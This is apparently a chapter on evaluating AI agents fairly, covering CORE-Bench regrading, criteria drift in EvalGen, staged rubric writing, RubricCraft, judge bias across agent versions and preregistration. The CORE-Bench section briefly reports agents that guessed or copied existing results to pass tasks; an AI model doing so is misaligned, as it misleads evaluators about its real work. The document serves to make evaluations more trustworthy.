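The tasks also changed in response to agents' runs. After a first round of trials, Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six, which left 24. They then studied the failures of the 12 Codex agents, removed five more tasks and regraded one. The published scores are for the same 12 agents on the remaining 19 tasks. Removing tasks because of failures can only help the agents that failed them, even though the five tasks may well have been faulty. An agent that now scores 100% could have scored 79% or less on the 24 tasks.

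### Correcting the benchmark for every agent

A fair correction needs a general rule that the researchers apply to every agent, and they have to check passes as well as failures. CORE-Bench v1.1, which Nadgir and colleagues released in June 2026, comes much closer to this than the December regrade. They made four changes to the grading and used them for all 20 agent runs in their comparison:

- The predicate accepts numbers that differ very slightly from the ends of the interval, by about one part in 100,000.
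- If the expected answer is a rounded number, the predicate also accepts the unrounded one.
- It treats the logical value `True` and the word "True" as the same answer.
- For a few ambiguous questions, it accepts every defensible answer. One paper's output contains three p-values that fit the question, for example, and any of them passes.

Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, adopted a different general rule in December 2025, which rounds the agent's number to the precision of the expected one. The table compares these rules for a result that was the same in all three manual runs. The last row shows a hypothetical rule that rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one.

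| Rule | Expected 96.124991, reported 96.12499100000001 | Expected 96.12, reported 96.124991 | Expected 96.124991, reported 96.12 | Expected 96.124991, reported 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original interval | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Inspect Evals | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Round both numbers | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Neither of the two real corrections, as their makers describe them, would accept 96.12 when the expected answer is 96.124991. Rounding both numbers would accept it, but would also accept 96, so an agent could pass more often by giving less precise answers. It would be better if the question asked for two decimal places and the predicate rounded both numbers to that precision.

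A looser tolerance also has to reject wrong answers that are close to the correct one. In one v1.1 task, GPT-5.4 calculated four similar measures of how well a method predicts drug targets, then reported the wrong one. An author can test a new tolerance on this kind of mistake before regrading any agents.

To check passes, Nadgir and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for agents that had guessed, copied an existing result or calculated the wrong thing. They let a pass stand if the agent had run only the part of the code it needed, but removed the task or the affected question if the agent had guessed or copied the answer. In total, they removed 16 of the original 45 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones, leaving 39.

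The researchers still checked failures more thoroughly than passes. They read every failed run themselves, but read a passing run only if the language model had flagged it. Reading a random sample of the other passing runs would have let them estimate how many shortcuts the model had missed.

On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scores 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks. In December, the gap was 16 tasks. The tasks have changed since then, and CORE-Agent had five hours per task in the new test while Claude Code had 45 minutes, so the two comparisons aren't quite equivalent. But the smaller gap makes it more likely that the predicate also rejected correct answers in the original CORE-Agent run, which nobody regraded.

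## EvalGen and the staged-criteria study: criteria that change when people read outputs

The Princeton team knew that an agent in CORE-Bench should report what the paper's code prints, and mostly had to fix how the predicate recognised a right answer. With open-ended work, whoever writes the predicate may not yet know what a good answer looks like. The most serious objection to settling a predicate in advance is that if people learn what they want only by reading outputs, the predicate will measure the wrong thing, however carefully it is worded.

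The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write graders. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changes their criteria. They named this criteria drift.

### How EvalGen chooses its checks

A developer starts with a prompt that a model will answer many times, such as an instruction to write product descriptions, and a batch of the model's outputs. EvalGen then works in four steps:

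1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, such as a limit on length. The user edits them, adds others, and chooses whether code or a judge model should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. An assertion is a small grader that returns true or false.
3. EvalGen runs the candidates on the outputs. While waiting, the user grades some of the outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
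4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the assertion that agrees best with the user's grades. A report card then shows how well the whole set agrees with them.

The user can also choose to grade at least five outputs before seeing any criteria.

EvalGen measures agreement in two ways. Coverage is the share of the outputs graded bad that at least one assertion rejects. The false failure rate is the share of the outputs graded good that at least one assertion rejects.

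Suppose a user grades ten outputs and calls six good and four bad. One assertion rejects two of the bad ones. A second rejects another bad one and also a good one. Together they have a coverage of 3/4, or 75%, and a false failure rate of 1/6, or 17%. EvalGen combines coverage C and false failure rate F into one number, called alignment:

alignment = 2·C·(1 − F)/(C + 1 − F)

Alignment here is 79%. Adding a third assertion that caught the last bad output but rejected two more good ones would raise coverage to 100% and the false failure rate to 50%, and alignment would fall to 67%. EvalGen would discard this assertion because it rejects a third of the good outputs on its own, which exceeds the 20% limit the researchers set for their user study.

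In the notation used for false passes and false fails, coverage is 1 − f and the false failure rate is 1 − s, if the user's grades are right and an output must pass every assertion. The report card probably overstates how well the assertions perform, because EvalGen uses the same grades to choose and score them.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that takes no user input on criteria, on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four assertions covered 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine covered 49%, and both tools had a false failure rate of 39%. For summaries of medical conversations, both tools covered only 33% of the bad outputs and had a false failure rate of 10%, but EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE used five. EvalGen used 16 grades per task, while SPADE had the grades for every output.

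Neither result would make a good success predicate. With EvalGen's product assertions, s is 0.61 and f is 0.27, so a true difference of ten points between two models would measure as about three points. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them graded all the outputs, so the test doesn't show how well someone who had read only a few outputs would choose criteria.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

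For the user study, Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products with language models. The researchers gave them a prompt with instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo to find up to three well-known entities in a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of assertions, and could change the prompt or the task. Three changed the prompt, and one of those switched to a different task.

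All nine participants began by skimming a table of 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first and then asked for suggestions, and two graded between five and ten outputs before asking. They deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Then they graded more outputs, studied the report card and ran the assertions on all 100 outputs. Some revised their criteria again, and more than half said they would have liked to continue.

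Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One person instead marked an output as bad, on two occasions, only to stay consistent with previous grades.

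These changes don't all have the same justification. A user who notices a new fault and adds a criterion for it has learned something about the task. A user who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have got used to a mediocre model. If the first outputs had come from a better model that extracted only proper nouns, the user might never have relaxed the rule. Someone comparing the two models would then apply a different standard depending on which outputs they read first.

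Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they were judging. They compare this to teachers, who often change a marking scheme as they find common mistakes, and to courts, where new cases keep testing a legal standard.

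Nine people are enough to show that criteria drift happens, even to experienced developers on a short and fairly simple task, but not how common it is. If the sample were random, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%. It wasn't random, because the participants had answered a Twitter post asking for people interested in "who validates the validators".

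This evidence falls well short of showing that nobody can settle criteria beforehand. Participants were working from somebody else's prompt, so they were partly learning what the task was. One of their disagreements also came from an ambiguous instruction in the prompt. If a tweet contains #Nike, "do not extract hashtags" could mean that the model should leave Nike out, or that it should write "Nike" without the symbol. One participant wanted the first and another wanted the second, but both got the same assertion, which only checked for a # character. An author who tried the instruction on one imaginary tweet could have found this ambiguity without seeing any outputs.

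The study doesn't show how much a person could achieve from the prompt alone, because every participant had glanced at the outputs first. No one tested whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. When asked whether the assertions matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### The same output, graded twice

People may also change a grade without discovering a new criterion. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, but their scores did not. A person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before anyone could be confident that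 their opinion had really changed.

The average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in one direction. Some of the changed grades in the EvalGen study may also have been inconsistency. An author who writes a new rule after every changed grade will sometimes be responding to random variation.

A much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), did find a steady shift. It analysed 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. For 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, the stronger model's share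 of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The researchers didn't have the text of the questions, so they can't completely rule out that people asked harder ones, although the trend held after controlling for topic and difficulty.

These voters raised their threshold for an acceptable answer rather than adding a criterion. Such a shift matters for any predicate tuned to human grades, because graders may mean something different by "good" in December than they did in January. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the trend by measuring how votes on other unchanged models moved in the same month. A predicate's author can do something similar by mixing some old outputs into each new batch and checking whether the graders still give them the same verdicts.

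### Criteria before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people for criteria before showing them any outputs and again afterwards, a comparison that the EvalGen study lacked. Their paper, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, appeared at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction.

The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Everyone worked through three prompts in their field, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease or for a hint on a half-solved equation. For each prompt, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. The study also ran five language models through the same exercise.

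| Group | Typical criteria from the prompt alone | Typical criteria after reading the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Professional standards, such as limits on added sugar or a step-by-step method for isolating a variable | Corrections of errors and gaps, and requests for clearer wording, better layout and encouragement |
| Lay users | Plain language, clear layout and affordable food | Missing details, such as a calorie threshold, and ways to make the advice easier to use |
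| Language models | General checks that repeated the prompt's requirements | Descriptions of what the answers already contained |

The experts did much of their most valuable work before seeing any outputs. Dietitians specified minimum amounts of protein and calculated safe calorie deficits, although these numbers weren't in the prompts. Teachers required an answer to identify the student's exact mistake. This is good evidence that criteria written in advance can be specific.

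But the experts still missed things. After one model recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that an answer should not include either. Dietitians had already listed some diets to avoid, so a more general rule about restrictive diets might have caught these two. Before reading the outputs, the nutrition experts wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterward they wrote an average of 4.2. Dietitians may not think to forbid confusing wording until they read a confusing answer.

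Criteria on some other subjects became less common. Before seeing outputs, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, but afterwards they wrote only 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the outputs may have narrowed the experts' attention. A simpler possible explanation is that the second count includes only new or revised criteria, so the experts had no need to repeat earlier ones. The experts also had more time to think, so a control group that spent the extra 15 minutes without seeing outputs would show how much the outputs themselves contributed.

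After reading the outputs, all three groups started writing criteria about the same visible features. A dietitian read an answer that opened with the verdict that a cereal was a poor choice, then required answers to give their verdict right away. Answers with bullet points led to criteria about bullet points. Some of these features are probably useful, but an answer can be good without them.

The language models tied their criteria most closely to the outputs they had read. One required an answer to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next logical step, because an answer it had read did so. A hint that began with another valid step would fail, just as correct patches fail when a test requires the reference solution's function name. The same model required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian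 wanted answers to avoid the term.

Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is criteria drift and how much is overfitting, in which criteria fit the answers people saw but fail to generalise. If those answers are flawed, the new criteria could even require the flaws. They recommend that experts first write criteria from the prompt alone and then, if there is money for it, review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Lay users would add criteria during usability tests, and language models would write criteria only from the prompt.

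This advice is sensible but untested. The researchers didn't grade any new answers with the criteria, so they don't know whether the early or late ones lead to more accurate verdicts. The models that wrote criteria date from 2024 or earlier and had only minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better.

### Should developers write evaluations first?

Practitioners disagree about eval-driven development, the practice of writing evaluators before building the features they test. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no." They argue that language models can fail in too many ways for a developer to predict, so evaluators written in advance waste effort on errors that may never occur. They advise developers to read outputs first and write evaluators for the errors they find. Shankar also led the EvalGen study, so their advice isn't independent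 confirmation of it.

They make an exception for constraints where the developer knows exactly what counts as success. For example, if a company's chatbot must never mention competitors, the developer can write a check for that early.

In its guide, Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which teams define a planned capability with an evaluation before any agent can pass it, then improve the agent until it does. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about unusual cases, and writing the evaluation forces them to decide. Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model arrives, running it on evaluations that had low pass rates shows which bets were right.

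The guide's qualifications bring it closer to the other side. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which someone must already have observed. It also calls a set of evaluations a "living artifact" that needs continual attention. Claude Code began with quick changes based on user feedback, and Anthropic added evaluations later.

Husain and Shankar draw on their consulting and teaching, and Anthropic draws on its own products and customers. Neither side offers a controlled comparison. Their typical examples also differ. A developer can specify in advance that a refund must appear in a database, but may have to read conversations to learn what makes an apology sound insincere.

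### Finding criteria and measuring with them

Much of the disagreement disappears if developers use one set of runs to find criteria and another to measure success. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by Husain and Shankar, describes something similar. It advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading examples, because reviewers working through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. It recommends that a developer personally annotate at least 30 transcripts and review about 100 in total, continuing until new ones reveal no new kinds of failure. This stopping rule assumes that criteria settle, at least for a while, which the EvalGen study gave reason to doubt.

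The guide is much stricter about the next step. For each kind of failure that needs a judge model, an expert labels 100 to 200 examples. The developer uses 10% to 20% of them as material for the judge's prompt and 40% to 45% to refine it, and leaves the rest untouched until a single final test. If the judge is overfitted, the developer has to revise it and collect a new test set.

That final test measures the judge, but the same separation works for measuring an agent. Suppose a company is building an agent that handles refunds. Before any runs, the author can write checks that the amount in the database is correct and that the agent doesn't mention competitors. The author then reads some trial runs. In an example from *AI Evals*, the agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a person, and a reader can see how much this frustrates customers only by reading the conversations.

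The author might now require the agent to explain the delay and pass on the customer's details. Regrading the old runs with this criterion would be unfair, because nobody had told the agent about it. The author should add the requirement to the agent's instructions, freeze the predicate and collect new runs. This lets the author use what they learned from reading outputs to improve the criteria, without adjusting them to fit the runs that count.

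New runs of the same tasks may still bias the comparison. If the author relaxed a rule after reading only one agent's runs, that agent will probably benefit again. The author can reduce this advantage by reading trial runs from every agent in the comparison, or from agents outside it, and by using different tasks for the final measurement.

Even after freezing, the final runs may reveal another fault that the criteria don't cover. The author can report the result under the frozen predicate, describe the fault, and add a criterion to the next version, which then needs new runs.

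The remaining dispute is mostly about purpose. *AI Evals* accepts that scores from different versions may not be comparable, because its readers want to improve a product and can track long-term progress through measures such as how many customers leave. People who publish rankings of agents don't have such measures, so they have to evaluate every agent with the same version.

Readers of a ranking also need to know how its criteria came about. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use judge models, includes questions about whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge and what their stopping criterion was. An author who stopped because new transcripts revealed no new kinds of failure has a better answer than one who stopped when the scores looked right.

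## Rubrics and judges adjusted to existing outputs

In the studies of criteria drift, people changed their criteria as they read outputs, but nobody then graded fresh outputs with the old and new criteria to see which worked better. Three papers from September and October 2026 come closer to such a test. In two of them, language models rewrite rubrics in response to existing outputs, and the researchers compare the results with controls. In the third, the judge stays the same, and the researchers test whether its error rates on one version of an agent still hold for the next.

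### RubricCraft: criteria from differences between attempts

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a Total column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires the column, correct totals, and no changes elsewhere. One attempt puts a formula in each row. Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update if somebody edits the sales figures. A third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

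The rubric gives the formulas and the pasted numbers the same score, because no criterion mentions the difference. It also doesn't say whether restyling a header counts as a change. Both gaps are easy to miss in the rubric alone but obvious beside the three attempts. The example comes from *RubricCraft*, by Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, whose system looks for such gaps automatically:

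1. Solver agents attempt the task, ideally with different models and settings.
2. A grader applies every criterion to every attempt and cites evidence for each verdict.
3. An analyser looks for criteria that reject good attempts, criteria that the grader can't decide from the evidence, and differences between attempts that no criterion covers. It also flags criteria that give every attempt the same verdict, though this is only a warning, because every attempt may rightly meet a safety requirement.
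4. A fixer edits the faulty criteria, and the grader and analyser run again. When the rubric passes these checks for most attempts, the system freezes it.

A repair that raises scores may have made the rubric fairer or merely more lenient. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore ignore the scores themselves and use four tests:

- **Agreement:** does the rubric accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, according to an outside standard?
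- **Fidelity:** does the grade follow the task's requirements, with credit for valid alternatives and nearly complete work?
- **Discrimination:** does the rubric separate outputs that differ in quality?
- **Stability:** does the same output get the same verdict when graded again?

They tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, with outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The outside standard was the benchmark's reference workbook, and an output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it had to change matched that workbook. One baseline was a simple rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the task and the source workbook alone. Another was RubricCraft's first draft, before any repair. The table shows results for 242 of Astra's outputs, 105 of them wrong, each graded three times.

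| Rubric | Wrong outputs it passed | Verdicts that changed between gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rubric | 47.3% | 7.4% |
| RubricCraft, first draft | 32.7% | 6.2% |
| RubricCraft, repaired on one model's attempts | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired on three models' attempts | 40.6% | 9.5% |

Almost all of the improvement over the simple rubric came before any repair. RubricCraft's first draft used a more careful prompt and a list of the differences between the source and reference workbooks. The comparison therefore shows the value of starting with a better prompt and a known answer, not the value of reading attempts. Repairs based on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts made no measurable difference to the grading of Astra's outputs.

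Repairs based on attempts by all three models changed 29 rubrics. The system had accepted 20 of these rubrics unchanged when it had only one model's attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four regressions and four neutral. They also found errors in the reference workbook for 11 of the 19 tasks.

This partly explains why the three-model repairs appear to pass more wrong outputs. Some of those outputs were probably right, and the reference was wrong. But some of the regressions were real, including one in which the repair accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Agreement among agents can hide a shared error as well as expose a bad reference. The LlamaIndex benchmark's draft answer key carried the same risk.

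The system repaired and validated these rubrics on the same outputs they were later used to grade, so Hasanbeig and colleagues don't present the three-model result as a gain on held-out outputs. The three models aren't very diverse either, since two come from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the rubrics, graded the outputs and produced a third of them.

The biggest improvement after the first draft came from recalculating each workbook in Excel before grading, not from changing the criteria. This cut RubricCraft's false passes by 16 to 18 percentage points. The agents had saved their workbooks without calculated values, so the judge had to work out the formulas itself. An author who saw only the wrong verdicts might have rewritten the rubric, even though the fault was in the workbooks.

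### Clearer clauses without human labels

Disagreement between judges can also reveal an unclear criterion. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a model can use such disagreement to repair a rubric without human labels. They split each rubric into clauses and had five judge models from three providers apply them to a development sample. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons, and rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most.

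Any rewriting might raise agreement, so the researchers included a control in which the same model edited an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested the rubrics on separate articles and conversations that already had human ratings. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters.

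| Material | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The right-hand column uses rank correlations for summaries and chat replies, and macro-F1 for medical conversations. Only the rise of 0.069 met the standard Han and Kim had set for an effect. The random edits produced almost no such rise, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. The random edits gave slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets, though these differences could be due to chance.

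Consensus on summaries rose on articles that the editing model had never seen, so overfitting to the development sample can't fully explain the rise. A more likely explanation is that disagreement between judges shows that a clause has two readings, but not which one the experts meant. For example, if a summary must cover "the important points" and the judges disagree about whether these include dates, the editor can make them agree by requiring dates, even if the experts never cared about dates.

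Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then settling them with a few human labels or the original instructions to annotators. Their null results are less conclusive than they may appear in the table. For the medical conversations, the model edited only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have interpreted its edits the same way it did.

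### One judge, many versions of an agent

Agent outputs change when developers release a new version, even if the rubric and judge stay the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches from 35 public entries for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The entries used different models or settings in the same scaffold. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts. Three judge models read each issue and patch, without seeing the tests or the agent's name, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The benchmark's tests supplied the reference verdict. The main analysis excludes a fourth judge that stopped responding partway through.

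The judges recognised most successful patches but also accepted many failed ones. GPT-5 mini accepted between 9.5% and 90% of failed patches, depending on the agent. On the same issue, the judges were more likely to accept a failed patch from a stronger agent than from a weaker one. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failed patches averaged 0.82. This correlation disappeared when Li randomly swapped verdicts among agents with the same test result on the same issue.

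A later check with eight entries from another scaffold, OpenHands, found a correlation of 0.94, though on the same 250 issues.

The tests are unreliable, so the stronger agents' "failed" patches may have been correct more often than the weaker agents'. To check, Li gave another model the reference patch and the tests. Among the failed patches it examined that most judges had accepted, the model disputed the test result for 23%, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No human has reviewed these patches yet.

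In 32 of the 60 comparisons (three judges, each on 20 pairs of versions), the judge's error detectably favoured one version over the other. With a simulated judge that treated all agents alike, this happened in about 1% of comparisons. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 was 4 points when measured by the tests, with an interval that included zero, but 10 to 16 points by the judges' scores. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so a judge can rank agents well overall and be unreliable for close comparisons.

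### A correction fitted on the wrong agent

The formula q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which links the observed pass rate q to the true success rate p, can have separate values for each version: s₀, f₀, p₀ and q₀ for the old one and s₁, f₁, p₁ and q₁ for the new one. Subtracting the old version's formula from the new version's and rearranging gives:

q₁ − q₀ = (s₀ − f₀)·(p₁ − p₀) + d

where d = (s₁ − s₀)·p₁ + (f₁ − f₀)·(1 − p₁)

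The first term is the true difference, shrunk as before. The term d is the extra score the new version gets because the judge treats its outputs differently. If the two versions are almost equally good, the first term is close to zero and d can easily determine which one appears better.

Suppose a team has labelled the old version's outputs and uses s₀ and f₀ to correct the new version's score. The result is:

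(q₁ − f₀)/(s₀ − f₀) = p₁ + d/(s₀ − f₀)

The correction removes the shrinkage but divides d by a number less than one, which makes the bias larger. In the following example, the new version is worse, but its failures are more convincing:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Correct outputs the judge accepts (s) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs the judge accepts (f) | 40% | 60% |
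| Observed pass rate | 70% | 76.5% |
| Corrected with the old version's s and f | 60% | 73% |
| Corrected with each version's own s and f | 60% | 55% |

Here d is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The new version is 5 points worse, but it appears 6.5 points better before the correction and 13 points better after. Ranking the two versions correctly requires labels for the new version's own outputs.

In Li's data, correcting with the old version's rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase is noise from dividing by a small s − f. But when Li simulated judges that treated all agents alike, the correction increased the error by a factor of at most 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

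In τ-bench's online shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was nine points higher than GPT-4o's according to the database check, but 17.8 points lower when GPT-6 Sol judged the conversations. The shop's policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. When the judge rejected conversations that had passed the database check, it cited the rule for almost a third of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's.

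Li had prompted the judge to assess whether the agent followed the policy, so the judge may have been right by that standard. The database check doesn't test whether the agent followed the rule. An author has to decide whether breaking the rule should fail a run before measuring the judge's errors. Otherwise, a disagreement about what counts as success looks like a mistake by the judge.

### Labelled outputs kept for a final test

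An adjusted rubric needs a final test on labelled outputs that weren't used to adjust it, as *AI Evals* recommends for a judge. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises against using those outputs to choose the threshold, write the judge's prompt or select its examples. The outputs should be split by task, because if two agents' attempts at the same task fall on opposite sides of the split, the rubric's author has already seen the kind of answer that the test contains.

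The set also needs enough failures. If 20 in every 1,000 outputs have a clear defect, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An author can deliberately include more failures without biasing s or f, because each is a rate within one group.

Reusing the same outputs to test a rubric makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten drafts of a rubric each give the right verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the author tests all ten on the same 100 outputs and keeps the one that scores best, its measured accuracy will be about 86% on average, although its true accuracy is still 80%. Editing a rubric after a disappointing test and retesting it on the same outputs has a similar effect.

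Some of the held-out outputs should come from agents that the author never used when writing the rubric. Suppose the author develops the rubric on runs by agents A and B, then tests it on new tasks with A, B and C. If it accepts 90% of correct work by A and B but only 70% of C's, the author has probably fitted it to what A and B's answers look like. *RubricCraft* did not test its three-model repairs this way.

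A good result for C still doesn't guarantee a good result for D, so the author has to label new outputs when the agent changes. Li recommends choosing tasks at random, getting trusted labels for both versions' outputs, and using those labels to calculate the difference between the versions. The judge's verdicts on all the tasks can then make the estimate slightly more precise.

The judge only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. With 80 labelled tasks, the interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it. Li gives the example of a 300-task benchmark where two versions get different results on a quarter of the tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the team must label about 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one. With that many labels needed, the team might as well label all 300 tasks. The judge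 is more useful for deciding which comparisons are worth labelling in full.

The labels can also be wrong, as are some of the spreadsheet benchmark's reference workbooks. If such errors affect one agent more than another, the comparison will be biased even with a perfect split between development and test outputs.

### Does it matter whose output the author is reading?

None of the three studies had a person adjust a rubric, so they can't show whether rubric authors unconsciously favour an agent they know. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence is about people and models applying criteria, or people choosing criteria in another setting.

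Authorship labels affect judgements of writing. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time with the correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. For the models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%. Evaluators also praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. The study tested preferences between human and AI writing, not between agents, but a rubric author with a similar bias could turn a favoured agent's habits into requirements.

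Hiding the models' names is easy, but it may not prevent bias when a model does the grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked unlabelled answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Giving the judges a rubric barely reduced this preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference in some judges that used a medical rubric, but relatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A model that edits a rubric might have similar preferences, though neither study tested that.

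The closest evidence about choosing criteria comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs associated with one gender. They decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the favoured gender had, rather than rating the applicants' strengths differently.

One of the jobs was police chief, for which one applicant was streetwise and the other well educated. The researchers swapped these descriptions between groups, according to the 2024 review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*. Participants tended to favour the man either way. When they had to decide which quality mattered more before they saw the applicants, the bias disappeared, according to the original paper's abstract, or shrank, according to the review.

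An author who hopes that agent A will win could likewise decide that brevity matters because A's answers are short. Whether authors do this is unknown, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give groups of authors the same outputs with the agents' true names, swapped names or no names, and compare how their rubrics grade new outputs. Another group could write criteria before seeing any outputs, as in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where annotators had to write at least three criteria before they could open the model's answer.

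## Preregistered evaluations: fixing the scoring rule before the runs

An author who chooses among several reasonable scoring rules after seeing the runs can end up announcing a winner between two equally good agents, even without favouring either. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means recording their methods and planned analysis beforehand. A few evaluations of language models have now tried preregistration, with mixed results.

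### Ten rules and two equal agents

Suppose agents A and B are equally good. A difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level if equally good agents would show one that large at most 5% of the time. With a single rule fixed in advance, the chance of a false winner is therefore 5%. With ten independent rules, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

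In practice, scoring rules grade the same runs, so their results are correlated. If the test statistics for every pair of rules have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten rules gives a false positive is about 29%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 13%. It falls to 5% only if all ten rules always lead to the same result.

Reasonable scoring rules can rank different agents first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) points out that in AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranks first under labels from the judge model GPT-4o-mini. The number of attempts also affects scores. On τ²-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raised scores by 18 to 20 percentage points.

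The choice of rule is most dangerous when agents are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified in pairs. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was either smaller than two points or too uncertain to show which agent was better. After Huang adjusted for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

### One choice is enough

Running ten tests and reporting the best one is often called fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The researcher has acted in good faith and may not realise there was a choice.

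The same thing can happen with the invoice predicate. An author reads the runs, notices that agent A often leaves "Ltd" off the supplier's name, and decides to accept the short form. The author then calculates and reports one score for each agent. But if agent B had lost points for an unusual date format, the author might have relaxed the date rule instead.

With ten independent rules, this author's chance of announcing a false winner could be as high as 40%, depending on how strongly the choice favors rules that show a difference between the agents. An author who picked a rule at random would still have a 5% chance.

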